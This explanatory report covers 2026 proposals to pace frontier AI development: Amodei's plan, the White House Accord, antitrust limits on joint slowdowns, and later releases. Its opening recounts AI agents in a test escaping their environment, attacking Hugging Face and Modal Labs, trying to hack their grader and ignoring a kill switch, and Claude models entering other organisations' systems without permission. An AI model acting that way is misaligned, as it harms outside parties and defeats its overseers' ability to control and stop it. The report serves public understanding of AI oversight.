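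Amodei's other reason is the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on a group of agents that used GPT-5.6 Sol and unreleased models. The agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs to get a higher score, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nobody had asked them to attack either company. Amodei writes that the agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. One agent did not respond to a "kill switch", so someone had to stop it manually, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

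The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one person's forecast, but the agents in the attack had already broken into other companies' systems just to do well on a test.

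Other companies have had this problem too. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta has disclosed an incident of its own. Amodei urged every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later said on a podcast that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to prepare.

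Employees were also pressing for a slowdown. In July, more than 1,000 of them signed a petition stating that the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the whole frontier and asking the US government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026). They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Some signatories went further. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the rapid self-improvement he expected to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that developers had to coordinate to survive it.

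Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned in the week before Amodei's essay. According to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), he said one of his reasons was that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Amodei's account of the race to the top relies on employees choosing the most responsible company. Coxon's departure put the same kind of pressure on Anthropic, though one resignation doesn't show how many colleagues agreed with him.

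### The three steps and the replies

Amodei published his plan on 12 September. He used "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they had done so. He did not mean that companies should stop training models.

| Step | What it involves | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access check safety practices and report incidents | Anthropic committed itself; Amodei wants governments to require the same of its rivals |
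| Democratic coordination | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Frontier developers in democracies, with government support |
| Global coordination | Agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify them | The US and other governments, including China's |

The only step that bound Anthropic would let outsiders verify a slowdown but would not by itself cause one. Verification matters because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model of sustained pacing, companies have more reason to race when they can hide their progress.

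For the third step, Amodei ranked four possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A speed limit on models that improve themselves would be harder still, and a substantial limit on AI development as a whole would be the hardest. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that he compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with a deterrent.

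Altman promised embedded evaluators at OpenAI and also accepted that AI progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and careful safety arguments take time and money. He thought OpenAI could begin without a new law or an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis also agreed with Amodei, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

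On 14 September, President Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". In another post he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. Senators from both parties were already negotiating a bill that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions. But Trump said existing powers were enough, which suggested he would not sign it.

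Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, thought market forces would keep AI safe. He thought companies already pace themselves until they are confident that customers will like a product. Market pressure works for faults customers notice, but Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the test that went wrong.

The third step has made the least progress. In November Amodei welcomed White House moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but it wouldn't limit how fast either country develops AI. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, called the international cooperation needed for a slowdown "highly unrealistic" for now. She suggested that governments could instead hold AI companies responsible for the risks of their technology or limit data centres' access to electricity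 and water.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his new official term for AI. Six executives signed with him: Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes much of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

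1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives reports from everyone involved.

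The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, so he could sign it without giving up his opposition to regulation.

A company could follow all four layers and still release models as fast as before. In this respect the accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments of 2024, which included a version of a pause, at least on paper. Huang signed two weeks after arguing that the market was enough, which also suggests that the accord required little.

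The third layer could still be useful, because six companies have publicly accepted a list that includes outside evaluation. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can look for an evaluator whose terms it likes. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times.

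### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

If the companies had added a speed limit to the accord, they might have broken the law. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they treat some kinds of agreement as illegal whatever the reason, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead explains that a joint pause looks like one of these, because competitors would be promising each other not to develop or release products.

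Good intentions might not help even if a court weighed benefits against harms. An American engineering society once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act rests on the view that competition produces better results. A court might treat AI differently, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who were not the companies' customers, but the companies cannot count on that.

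Felstead discusses a scheme by two researchers, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models. The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange it:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure | Low, because the developers have not agreed on anything |
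| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test still restricts the others |
| The developers sign a joint agreement to pause | High, because a court could treat it as a plain limit on output |

A pause is more likely to last if companies commit to it, tell each other about failed tests, check compliance and penalise cheating. But the same steps would help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an illegal agreement. A company that lost in court could owe three times the damage it caused, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

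#### How much this has prevented

Antitrust worries appear to have limited cooperation even on matters much smaller than a pause. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) gives the example of distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a competitor's model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all disclosed large distillation campaigns by Chinese developers. But the head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

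The people who wrote the article had earlier drafted a proposal for an exemption, so they have an interest in showing that one is needed. They acknowledge that competition and personal rivalries also hold back cooperation. A company that doesn't want to help its rivals can also use legal risk as an excuse.

The law became less clear in late 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines did not mention AI, but they gave companies some idea of what officials would accept. The agencies have since asked the public for ideas on replacing them.

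#### The proposed exemptions

The closest precedent comes from cybersecurity. In 2014 the same two agencies announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats. That reassured companies about federal enforcement but did not protect them from private lawsuits or claims under state law. Congress passed an explicit exemption the following year. In an earlier article for Lawfare, Felstead suggested a similar law for AI safety, or safe harbours within existing laws that would set conditions under which companies could cooperate without liability.

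Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced such a bill on 23 July 2026. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage, but the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) itself covers much more. It would let companies share information about listed risks, including weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of models, provided they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction.

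A company relying on the exemption in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely to reduce one of those risks. This requirement is a sensible safeguard against abuse, but companies may find it hard to meet, because a joint delay that protects the public can also protect the market leader's profits. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the overall risk. The notices would be secret, so customers and researchers might never learn that companies had agreed to a delay.

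The idea predated Amodei's essay, as the House Rules Committee (2026) had received an amendment with similar wording in June. In mid-September NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reported, citing one unnamed person, that the Banks–Schiff bill was now part of the annual defence bill. Two days later *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption earlier in the year, but its headline said only that they "sought" one, so it is unclear whether the provision survived. Lawmakers were still trying to add other measures to the defence bill in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

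The developers disagree on what they need. Amodei wants a narrow waiver, while OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver to do so. This may be partly because those talks seem to have concerned safety cooperation rather than an agreement to slow down. But in October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

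#### Whether safety cooperation is a cartel

Officials are suspicious of these requests. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect leading companies from challengers. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, thinks companies can already work together on security threats without an exemption. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, also thinks current law is flexible enough and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern.

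These officials are probably right about sharing information on a newly discovered weakness. Their argument is weaker for a joint slowdown, because competitors are supposed to decide independently how fast to develop AI and when to release a model. New guidance could not fully solve this problem, since private plaintiffs could still sue.

Project Glasswing raises a related concern, because a critic could reasonably describe it as a club that protects large companies first. Its partners, which include some of the world's largest companies, had a powerful security tool for about nine weeks before smaller competitors could buy anything similar. Anthropic's defence is that these organisations maintain software and services that many other people depend on. The project did not begin as an agreement between rivals to limit output, since Anthropic decided on its own to withhold Mythos Preview.

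If OpenAI and Google had agreed to offer comparable models only to the same partners, the arrangement would have looked much more like a cartel, since it could have protected the companies from competition. It might also have been safer, because it could have protected the public from hackers and slowed distillation. Just Security points out that a limited release may not slow distillation unless every developer with a comparable model limits access too, since a Chinese developer needs to reach only one of them.

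Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds. Companies that obeyed it would not be conspiring with each other, and the government would set the terms, rather than the companies that profit from them. He does not expect Congress to pass such a law soon.

### Whether anyone slowed down

Both leading developers released new flagship models in November. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper version, GPT-6.2 Sol, mid-month. Artificial Analysis, which independently tests models, ranked Astra second on 17 November, behind Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2.

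Progress remained fast. In March, the best models had scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. Fable 5.2 scored 79%, Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

The White House Accord cannot have required either company to delay a release, because none of its four layers sets a date or a limit. The best-documented delays of 2026 had other causes. The government caused the interruptions to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI's August pause came before Amodei's essay, and its September pause followed another model's escape. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build its successors is closer to what Amodei proposed, but it is not an agreement with anyone else.

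Some developers may have slowed down despite the November launches. Altman said progress should be slower than it could be, but outsiders cannot see how fast OpenAI would otherwise have gone. A developer could make its restraint easier to check by publishing the dates a model was ready for release and reached customers, and having an embedded evaluator confirm both.

#### The two share offerings

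Anthropic and OpenAI had both been preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI said in September that it would not do so in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Safety may have been a reason for the delay, but the company also had a commercial one, because its growth had disappointed investors and its losses were rising.

Anthropic went ahead with its IPO on 19 November. It raised about $81 billion, and its shares rose 17% on the first day, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Investors evidently did not think Amodei's call for a slowdown would ruin the company. They may have thought the slowdown would be mild or would never happen.

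The listing may make Amodei's plan harder to carry out, though it does not contradict the plan, which never included a promise to stay private. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Although Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, it still has to meet these commitments. To do so, it needs its revenue to keep growing quickly, and stronger models are its main way of achieving that.

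#### Choosing what to limit

A joint slowdown would also need a way to track how fast AI is advancing. Computing power is the obvious candidate because it is easier to measure than intelligence, but it could mislead, as Jared Kaplan explained on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In recent years, better algorithms have contributed more to the growth in models' capabilities than extra computing power has. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

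California and New York use the same figure as the threshold for their AI laws, so a speed limit based on it could miss many of the models it was meant to slow. Even a strict cap would become less effective as methods improved. If developers could get three times as much from each operation, a model trained at the cap would match one that previously needed three times the computing power.

Limits on computing power could still help, since Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But a good speed limit would also have to be based on measurements of what models can do. If rivals shared those measurements directly, they would be exchanging the kind of information that worries antitrust officials. An outside evaluator could instead collect the results and tell each company only whether everyone had stayed within the limit.

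### Marketing, moats and the replies

Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions. He argues that all three steps benefit Anthropic, which could revise them as soon as they got in its way. He points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share offering. He adds that banks admit government supervisors because the law requires it, and he doubts that monitoring works without legal force behind it.

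A slowdown that applied equally to every developer would tend to preserve the existing ranking, which Anthropic led. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a handful of labs in one country would set the rules for everyone. Ferguson's remark about moats reflects the same worry.

Self-interest does not fully explain the support, however. OpenAI and xAI were behind Anthropic, so a freeze would have taken away their chance to overtake it. They could still benefit if new rules kept out smaller companies and cheaper Chinese models. In his question about industries that ask for their own ruin, Trump assumed that regulation hurts the companies that request it, but a leading company may gain if regulation hurts its competitors more.

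Others suspect the warnings are marketing, because a company that calls its technology dangerous is also calling it powerful. But AI-related shares fell around the world on the first trading day after the September statements, so investors at least took a slowdown seriously. The Hugging Face attack was also bad publicity for OpenAI, since it showed customers that the company had lost control of its own agents.

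Amodei answers the charge of hypocrisy by arguing that stopping alone would leave less careful companies in front. The race models partly support him, since Gan found that rivals would respond only partially if one lab slowed down. Anthropic can use this argument to justify not pausing alone, but it could also use it to justify almost anything else that keeps it in the lead. It could more easily show its sincerity by continuing to support strict rules once Congress is close to passing them.

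### Withholding a discovery together

Anthropic and OpenAI acted together more concretely on 5 December, when their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) disclosed that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. According to the companies, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards by mid-2027, sooner than they had intended.

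Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed, after a briefing from the US government, that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). This outside confirmation matters because people may also suspect that a secret discovery is marketing.

Withholding the methods was a small collective action problem, because either company could have made the other's silence pointless by publishing. It was much easier to coordinate than a general slowdown, since only two companies had announced such findings, both had already told the government, and neither had to give up a product that customers were waiting to buy. The agreement also resembles the sharing of security threat information that antitrust officials already accept.

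It did not slow the development of the models behind the discovery. Both companies found the weaknesses while testing models they had not yet released.
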